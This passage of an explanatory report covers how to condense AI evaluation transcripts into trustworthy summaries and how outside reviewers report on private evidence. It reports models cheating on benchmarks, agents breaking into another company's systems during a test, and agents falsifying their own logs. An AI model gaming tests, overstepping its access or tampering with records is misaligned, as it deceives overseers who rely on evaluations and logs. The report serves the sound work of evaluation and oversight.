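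ISED proposes a different kind of layering, based on who may see each layer. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments would get more sensitive material, and developers would get the full details of any weaknesses. This handles dangerous information better than a single public document can, but everyone outside the trusted group still has only the public layer in place of the record.

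## How to condense thousands of transcripts

However many layers a report has, someone has to condense the transcripts into its shortest statement. This is fairly simple for a score, because a grader has already reduced each run to a number. It is harder for a claim about behavior, such as that a model rarely cheated. Someone has to search the transcripts for cheating, and readers can't weigh the claim unless they know how much of them the search covered and how often it makes mistakes.

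### Why transcripts don't add up like accounts

The postal inspector in Bray's case could turn more than 1,200 sales forms into four charts because every form had the same boxes. Each entry in a ledger likewise has a date, an account and an amount, so two accountants who add up a column should get the same total, and an auditor short of time can start with the largest payments. A transcript has a few fields like these, such as its length and the tools the agent used, but no field for whether the agent cheated, gave up or lied.

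Searching for keywords helps only a little. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives a worked example from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and several other organizations. They wanted to find refusals in 1,247 transcripts of models attempting hacking challenges. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the models refused in many different ways, sometimes without any obvious keyword.

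Evaluators may also have to change their definitions as they read. Dubois and colleagues had sorted transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They then noticed that some models abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this. Counts made under the two definitions are not comparable, so evaluators should give the final definition in the summary and confirm that they applied it to every transcript.

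Rare events are the hardest to summarize. A few wrong entries in a ledger usually matter little if they barely change the total, but in a safety evaluation, one run in which a model did something dangerous may matter more than the other 99,999, and it won't show up in any average. The important moment can also be hard to find within a single run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent transcripts in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Someone who notices a problem at the end of such a transcript may have to read back through most of it to find the cause.

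### Which runs, and what counts

Evaluators have to account for every run when they search transcripts, just as they do when they report a score. Dubois and colleagues kept only complete runs in their example, but a run may be incomplete because of something the model did. Saying that evaluators searched "all transcripts" can therefore mislead readers if the evaluators had already removed some.

People summarizing transcripts must define what they are looking for, and how often they find it can depend heavily on the definition. In late 2025 CAISI, which tests models for the US government, published the results of a search for cheating in its own evaluations. On a set of 40 hacking challenges called Cybench, it found only four runs in which a model solved a challenge by looking up the answer online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. But all 14 models tried at least once to guess an answer without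 solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their runs. None of the guesses worked. A summary could accurately report that cheating was very rare or that it was widespread, depending on whether it counted only successful cheating or all attempts.

A summary should also give both the number of runs and the number of tasks in which models cheated. CAISI found that several models exploited the same loopholes in particular tasks on CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. If a model cheats in ten runs of one faulty task, the evaluators have probably found one loophole rather than ten separate lapses. The calculations that follow treat each transcript as independent, so they overstate how informative a sample is when it includes repeated runs of the same task.

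### What people can learn from 300 transcripts

Suppose an evaluation has produced 100,000 transcripts, and call a transcript bad if it contains the behavior the evaluators are looking for. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec (2025) collected 6,390 transcripts of models attempting hacking tasks, many over 10,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, reading a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes, and reading 100,000 of them takes about 33 working years. The evaluators read 300 chosen at random, which takes one person about five weeks, and find no bad transcripts.

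If 1% of all the transcripts were bad, the chance that 300 random ones would all be good would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the rate of bad transcripts is therefore about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of transcripts read gives roughly the same figure.) In a record of this size, 1% is 1,000 transcripts, so the evaluators have good evidence that no more than about 1,000 are bad, but they can't conclude that none are.

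The sample is even less useful for finding rare cases. If 100 of the 100,000 transcripts are bad, a random sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluators would have to read about 3,000, which would take one person a year.

These figures assume that people notice everything bad in the transcripts they read. If they notice only 80%, the upper bound rises from about 1,000 to about 1,240. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, assumed 80% when planning their study. They calculated that to rule out a rate above 5%, people would have to read about 75 transcripts and find nothing. By the same reasoning, ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,750 transcripts.

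CAISI's results suggest that real rates can be this low. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software, CAISI found that o3 had copied from a later version of the code in two of 498 runs. Someone who read 50 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss such infrequent behavior and recommends using AI models to search the transcripts.

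### How accurately models read transcripts

A scanner is an automated tool that searches each transcript for a particular pattern. Some scanners are simple keyword searches, but the more capable ones are AI models with written instructions. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a scanner that gives three models the transcript, a list of the kinds of cheating possible on that benchmark with examples, the original score, and the intended solution. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases in which the average confidence was at least 5, and people confirmed every successful cheat. CAISI warned that the scanner might have missed some cheating.

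CAISI deliberately began with scanners that flagged too many cases, because reviewers can discard false alarms but won't see cases the scanners miss. It found that the scanning models were more reliable when they had the intended solution. Without it, they often flagged unusual but legitimate solutions as cheating.

Scanners can detect a clearly defined behavior very accurately. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals in 400 samples. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the scanner catches, and 1 is perfect.) But one researcher provided all the labels used to score the scanner. It is also unclear which model the score belongs to, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the score for Sonnet 4.

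Mohl and colleagues set a harder test. They built scanners for four flaws that make a benchmark result unreliable, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five people judged a sample of transcripts that the scanners had flagged and a sample that they had not, and the team weighted the results to represent the whole collection. The table gives the share of flawed transcripts that each model caught and the share of sound ones that it wrongly flagged:

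| Flaw | GPT-5.4: caught | GPT-5.4: wrongly flagged | Sonnet 4.6: caught | Sonnet 4.6: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Even at the lowest false alarm rate here, 3%, a scanner would wrongly flag 3,000 of 100,000 sound transcripts. The scanners often made mistakes because they lacked information about how a test was meant to work. For example, they flagged missing software as a fault on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, where installing the software is part of the task. They also flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench for access to the answer, probably because its tasks require agents to look for information they are not supposed to have.

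But the scanners also found real problems that people might well have missed. In one CORE-Bench task, an agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off the resulting graph. It read the labels in the source code instead, without ever running the programs, and its answer gave no sign of this.

These accuracy figures are uncertain. The human judges could see the scanners' output while making their judgments, which may have increased agreement, and Dubois and colleagues recommend against this where possible. Mohl and colleagues accept that their judges probably missed some flaws too. They also found few examples of some flaws, so the true figure for GPT-5.4 on broken tools could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. They did not try to maximize either model's performance, so a scanner built for one benchmark might do better.

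Other studies report accuracies that seem much higher. In *AutoRAS* (2026), four models agreed with people on 95% to 97% of 900 yes-or-no judgments about failures in 100 transcripts. But accuracy is a poor measure when the answer is nearly always no. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, a scanner that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but finds none of the bad ones.

Long transcripts make the task harder. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models could find the first error in an agent's work, and their accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of the transcripts. A scanner validated on short transcripts may therefore miss much more in long ones. The table's two columns for each flaw suggest that the choice of model matters too, and *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) also found that it mattered which of three scanner models it used. Evaluators who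 change the model therefore have to measure the scanner's errors again.

A model can also shorten each transcript so that people can read more of them. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns a long run into a narrated series of phases and lets people spot-check the narration. This may save a lot of reading, but the narration is itself a summary and can omit something important. Mohl and colleagues cite the BenchGuard experiment, in which a model looked for faults in scientific benchmarks. On one benchmark, giving the model full transcripts raised the share of known faults it found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On another, only summaries of the transcripts were available, and the benefit was inconsistent. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the summaries left out something important.

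### From flags to an estimate

The number of transcripts that a scanner flags is not the number of bad ones. To get from one to the other, evaluators need the scanner's sensitivity, which is the share of bad transcripts it catches, and its false-flag rate, the share of good ones it flags by mistake. (Many papers give the specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-flag rate.)

Suppose a scanner with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-flag rate searches the 100,000 transcripts and flags 1,200. If there were no bad transcripts at all, it would still flag about 1,000. Each bad transcript adds 0.8 of a flag on average, but it also means one fewer good transcript, which removes 0.01 of a flag. The 200 extra flags therefore imply 200 divided by 0.79, or about 253 bad transcripts. As a formula:

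estimated rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

Here that is (0.012 − 0.01) ÷ (0.8 − 0.01), or about 0.25%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to models that grade other models' answers.

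If the false-flag rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, the same 1,200 flags would imply about 881 bad transcripts, three and a half times as many. A reader who knows only that the scanner flagged 1.2% of the transcripts can't tell these two cases apart.

For common events, the correction may hardly matter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-on packages for agents. Its scanner had 82.5% sensitivity and a 5.8% false-flag rate, and it flagged 26.1% of the packages. The corrected estimate was 26.5%, because the misses and false flags almost canceled out. But if that scanner searched 100,000 transcripts of which 100 were bad, it would flag nearly 5,900, and only about 83 of those would be bad. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly concludes that false flags cause most of the error when violations are rare.

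Evaluators rarely know the false-flag rate precisely enough for this purpose. If they test the scanner on 1,000 good transcripts and it wrongly flags 10, they would estimate the rate at 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That uncertainty alone widens the estimate of 253 bad transcripts to a range from zero to more than 800. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this kind of uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labeled answers are enough to make the interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That may be precise enough for comparing test scores, but a 10-point interval covers 10,000 transcripts in a record of 100,000.

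The formula is also unreliable when the scanner is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools, the denominator would be 0.17 minus 0.08, or 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would change the estimate by 11 points. If the scanner flags fewer transcripts than its false-flag rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction in a study of peer review, replaced such results with zero. A zero of this kind means that the scanner flagged no more transcripts than false alarms alone would explain, so there may still have been real cases.

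Zero flags can be misleading too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that checked the work of agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. It concluded that a reported rate of zero from such a checker puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also checked. Misses are often not independent. If a scanner doesn't recognize a particular trick, it will probably miss every transcript in which a model uses it. It could therefore flag none of 50 bad transcripts, whereas a scanner with an independent 20% chance of catching each one would almost certainly flag at least one.

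Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by having people read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged transcripts. In the example, about 17% of the flagged transcripts are actually bad if the false-flag rate is 1%, and about 59% are if it is 0.5%. Reading 100 flagged transcripts would easily distinguish the two cases.

It is harder to estimate how many unflagged transcripts are bad because there are so many of them. Suppose people read 200 of the 1,200 flagged transcripts and find 34 bad ones. That implies about 204 bad transcripts among all those flagged, with a range of about 150 to 270. They also read 500 of the 98,800 unflagged transcripts and find no bad ones. The upper bound on the share of unflagged transcripts that are bad is then about 0.6%, so the scanner could have missed up to about 590. To lower that number to 100, people would have to read about 3,000 unflagged transcripts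 and still find no bad ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the unflagged transcripts, which evaluators may be least inclined to read.

Measuring sensitivity directly is even more work. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate takes about 100 confirmed bad transcripts. To find that many, people must read about 1,000 transcripts if 10% of the record is bad, or the entire record if only 100 in 100,000 are bad. An alternative is to create bad transcripts and count how many the scanner catches. Mohl and colleagues did this while developing their scanners, but they did not use the artificial cases to measure accuracy. Artificial cases may well be easier to spot than real ones, so a summary should state when it relies on them.

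A summary that gives a rate for some behavior should therefore print:

- the number of runs that took place, the number left out and why, and the number searched;
- the definition of the behavior, and whether the count covers attempts or only successes;
- the number of transcripts flagged;
- how many flagged and unflagged transcripts people read, how they chose them, and how many bad ones they found in each group;
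- the scanner's sensitivity and false-flag rate, with margins of error and a description of the transcripts used to measure them;
- the estimated number of bad transcripts, with its margin of error.

In the example, a developer could write in one sentence that its scanner flagged 1,200 of 100,000 transcripts, that human reviewers found the behavior in 34 of 200 flagged transcripts and none of 500 unflagged ones, and that the full set probably contains 150 to 270 flagged cases and up to 590 that the scanner missed. The definition of the behavior and the scanner's error rates could go in a note. If the evaluators never measured the error rates, the summary should call the 1,200 a count of flags and give no estimate of how common the behavior is.

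### Severe cases, chosen excerpts and random ones

A rate also counts all bad transcripts equally. Mohl and colleagues had people score each flaw from 0 to 3, based on how clear it was and whether it affected the result. Evaluators could use a similar scale for harmful behavior and describe every case with the highest score individually. Each description should cover what the model did, what it had been told to do, whether it succeeded, and how the evaluators found the case. A reader learns almost nothing from a rate of 0.001%, or one severe case in 100,000 transcripts, but a paragraph about that case might change the reader's decision.

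The list should include severe cases found by accident, even if the scanner missed them. These should count toward the estimated rate only if they were part of a random sample, but they are often the most informative cases because they show what the scanner can't detect.

Developers often print excerpts from transcripts as illustrations. Readers tend to assume an excerpt is typical, but someone may have chosen it because it was dramatic, reassuring or easy to follow. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to use examples only for communication and to base conclusions on statistics from the whole collection.

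A developer can publish a few randomly drawn transcripts alongside the ones it chose, and label each kind. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a provision on sample outputs.) Readers could use the random ones to see what an ordinary run looks like, whether the grader's decisions seem fair and whether agents kept running into broken tools. But they couldn't use them to judge rare behavior, because if 1% of transcripts are bad, five random ones have only about a 5% chance of including any.

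The developer must not be able to redraw the random sample until it likes the result. An outside reviewer could draw the sample from a complete list of runs, or the developer could commit to a sampling method before the runs begin. If a sampled transcript contains dangerous details, the developer should remove those details and print the rest, because replacing the transcript with a harmless one would make the sample no longer random.

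### Reading a very large record in six days

An investigation in July and August 2026 shows how much material can be condensed under time pressure. After the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, ten times what Kapoor and colleagues paid to produce all 21,730 of their runs.

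METR is unusually clear about how it got the transcripts. OpenAI first gave it about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection helps readers learn how the worst behavior happened, but not estimate how many agents took part. After METR noted this sort of limitation in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, by searching for any agent that had used the main message board during the period.

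METR also checked how complete this larger collection was by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is large enough to support that figure, since tracing all 100 would give a 95% lower confidence bound of about 97%. But many of the transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that it had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Other evaluators could run the same check if they have a second record, such as billing data or network logs, to compare with their transcripts.

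The report also discloses errors. A scanner found 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which agents had falsified part of their own log. METR knew that the scanner had missed some cases, including one by a central participant, and expected the true share to be somewhat higher. The scanner also found that at least 20% of agents had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50%. METR reported both figures and explained the difference, so readers can see how much the result depends on the definition.

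The AI agents doing the analysis made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people had trouble checking. METR found that the analysing agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so the anecdotes they selected may have been too charitable. METR also could not rule out deliberate deception, because the model reading the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models under investigation.

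METR said it was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people could investigate by hand, but that it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Both points seem right. METR's broad findings, such as the number of messages, rest on simple searches and counts that are unlikely to be far wrong. Its smaller percentages and its accounts of why particular agents acted as they did deserve less weight, because they depend more on the AI agents' judgment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists the reliance on these agents among the investigation's main limitations and recommends that outside evaluators work inside AI companies continuously. That would at least give evaluators time to measure their scanners' errors before an incident.

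### When to release the results themselves

Sometimes the best summary is a short one with the data attached. A developer can release a table of item-level results, with one row per run showing the task, score, tokens used, and any flags or human judgments. Or it can release full logs of everything the model wrote and did.

Item-level results are most useful when readers disagree about how to count results. With a row for each of METR's runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, readers could count the cheats in a fourth way or leave out tasks they considered faulty. They could also compare two models task by task. The rows don't need to include the questions or answers, so a developer could often publish them even for a test on a dangerous subject.

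Full logs are better than summaries when readers may want to look for something the evaluators did not think of. The SWE-bench project publishes logs for the entries on its leaderboard. After someone discovered that agents could find solutions in the project history of the software they were repairing, outsiders searched the logs to see how much this had affected the results. A table of scores would not have helped them, because nobody had known to record that behavior. Similarly, CAISI found by reading transcripts other evaluators had posted that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access.

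Evaluators can't always release logs, because logs can help someone build a weapon or, like published test questions, end up in training data. Logs of real conversations also contain personal information. Developers regard some details as trade secrets, especially the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of such reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

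Most of these reasons apply to only part of a record. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. This lets outsiders check how the evaluators ran the test, and publication spoils only some of the tasks. Evaluators could also give solutions only to people who ask for them. If a developer can't share any transcripts, CAISI recommends that the developer describe the test settings and how it searched for cheating. Readers can then judge the method, but unless someone from outside has seen the transcripts, they can't check whether the developer followed it or what it found.

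## How outside reviewers report on evidence the public cannot see

A developer that won't publish its transcripts, logs or staff surveys can still show them to an outside reviewer, who then tells the public whether the published account is fair. A judge does something similar under the Classified Information Procedures Act, comparing a summary with secrets the defense may never see. But an AI reviewer usually can't force the developer to hand over evidence, and may need its permission to publish. Some laws are beginning to require audits, but most reviews so far have been voluntary.

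### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had reached the top of the scale on most tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The report gave the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

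METR spent about seven weeks reviewing this part of the report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how the company had followed up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from internal monitoring.

The sentence in the risk report omitted that five of the 16 participants had first given a different answer, which Anthropic had disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic contacted the five and wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic said that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR's more accurate version was that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one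 did not directly answer.

Miscounting one reply out of 16 is a small error. The answer options matter more, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have picked the same option as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic could have defended its sentence even if all 16 had believed the chance was 45%. Such estimates would be a poor basis for calling a catastrophic risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

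The follow-up may also have biased the result toward lower risk, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question and underrated the model, nobody would have found out. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

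The wording of the survey may have had a similar effect. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that brings stricter protections, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees can answer such questions accurately, especially about a model they have not used much, because people in its own trials had estimated the effect of AI on their work poorly.

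Even with better questions, Anthropic's argument would have had two gaps. Anthropic assumed that models would automate AI research before other fields, so it treated AI research as an early warning for the rest. METR thinks this assumption is probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic also ruled out only the full automation of AI research. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up greatly and bring many of the same dangers.

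### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

METR gives separate ratings for information and reasoning. The information rating depends on whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities that it could easily clear up. The reasoning rating depends on whether the evidence supports the claim. A "significant" issue casts real doubt on a claim but leaves the report's main conclusion standing, while a "critical" one would make METR disagree with that conclusion. These are the ratings for three of the main claims in METR's updated review:

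| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's original report on Opus 4.6, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only that report to go on. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The private material from Anthropic helped, but METR did not think it was enough.

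Some of that other evidence came from months of public use, so Anthropic could not have had it when it released the model. METR's agreement in May is therefore good evidence that the risk was low, but weak evidence that Anthropic had sufficient grounds to say so in February. Auditors working under ISA 810 likewise keep their opinion on a company's accounts separate from their opinion on the summary of those accounts.

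METR's updated review gives "sufficient" ratings for information to a text that Anthropic had not yet published. On April 27, METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review. The original covered the report as it then stood and listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements, so METR removed both complaints. Someone who reads only the updated version will find no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends the original, and promised a further review if the actual changes affected its opinions.

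Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could also remove sensitive information from METR's review, and because the process was still a pilot, it could block publication altogether. It did neither, and the published review was fairly critical. METR could tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people could at least have noticed if no review came out. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

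METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR (2026) received the five passages the company removed from the public version. But a developer can truthfully say that it redacted nothing if it never put the evidence in the document. The section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and the survey.

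### How much a reviewer may publish

A paper by Charnock and colleagues for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, sets out options for what the public is told about embedded assessments, in which reviewers work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. At one extreme, the public never learns that a review took place. If reviewers are allowed to announce the review but not its findings, people may wrongly take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate.

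A summary report covers the scope, main findings, reviewer's access, limitations and recommendations, but doesn't give the supporting evidence in detail. It takes less work than a detailed report and is less likely to expose secrets, but the reviewer and developer may disagree about what belongs in it. For example, Charnock and colleagues say a developer might want to leave out a near miss that did no harm but revealed an important weakness. A detailed report also gives the evidence and reasoning, so readers can tell firm conclusions from tentative ones. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, but they care more about guaranteeing that developers can't block the findings than about the report's length.

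They also want the reviewer to have the final say over the text. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for redactions, and would later publish its own response to the recommendations. Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication of the findings as long as the purpose and dates of the review become public. This clause might encourage more developers to take part, but those with the worst results would have the strongest reason to use it.

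When a report is redacted, readers wonder what is missing. A redaction statement can help by describing what kind of information the developer removed and whether it bears on the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has one near the top. The statement says that, except where the text notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

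METR acknowledges the limits of this assurance. Companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report omits several interesting details that supported its main claims, without telling readers where. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could withdraw without disclosure before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

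METR's wish to keep good relations with the companies also affected what it chose to publish. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may have been reasonable, but readers would not have known about them if METR had printed only the redaction statement.

A redaction that doesn't affect a reviewer's conclusions may still matter to readers with other questions. METR's statement concerns its own conclusions about rogue agents. An insurer might want to know how often agents damaged files by accident, and METR could remove that information without affecting those conclusions. The statement would be more useful if it also named the type of information removed, such as "incident frequencies", so that these readers would know what they were missing.

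### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let reviewers work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said reviewers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Charnock and colleagues report that his proposal would let a developer redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not redact a finding because it was unfavorable. OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

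Reuters, citing two people familiar with the private talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of October 5. The companies feared reviewers would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said reviewers it already knew controlled their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

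At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

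OpenAI gives a different account. It said in a statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described and was unrelated to their raising safety concerns. The company was not more specific, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three had said in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

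Outsiders can't tell from the public statements whether OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Even if it was, its remaining staff may now be more cautious with reviewers, who often depend on staff to tell them what else to ask for. OpenAI said in the same statement that it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are clearly better than those in the spring, when Anthropic could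 have suppressed METR's review entirely.

Other reviewers have weaker rights than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of reviewers, and those in the lowest tier must get Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Both METR and SecureBio could truthfully call their work an outside review, so readers need to know which terms each reviewer worked under.

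On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

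Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of reviewers but argues that OpenAI gave them much less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The projects are short, the reviewers can talk to only some of the staff, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI says the agreements are a first phase that meets its commitments under September's White House accord, and it has preliminarily agreed to a broader second assessment by METR. Judging the program would be fairer once that assessment has taken place or fallen through.

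The terms differ enough that a reader should look them up before relying on a review:

| Review | What the developer can do to the text | What the reviewer can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February report | Block it, or redact sensitive information | That the review is under way, and whether there were redactions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Redact any non-public information about itself, or withdraw silently beforehand | Which redactions METR thinks highly relevant |
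| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Refuse approval | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's highest tier (METR since October) | Require narrowly defined redactions | That it disputes a redaction |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, or decline to confirm what staff said | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

### What readers should know about the reviewer

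A reviewer with full control over its text may still have reasons to soften it. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They told Reuters that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting reviewers after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Financial ties to the developer can have a similar effect. Anthropic's first named embedded reviewer was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the companies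 they assess.

To bring such facts into the open, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every audit report include six kinds of context:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated and why, and what changes would make the findings out of date;
- how they did it, and how to interpret the scores;
- what access, time, computing power and money they had;
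- the integrity of the process, including who chose the auditors and how they were paid;
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

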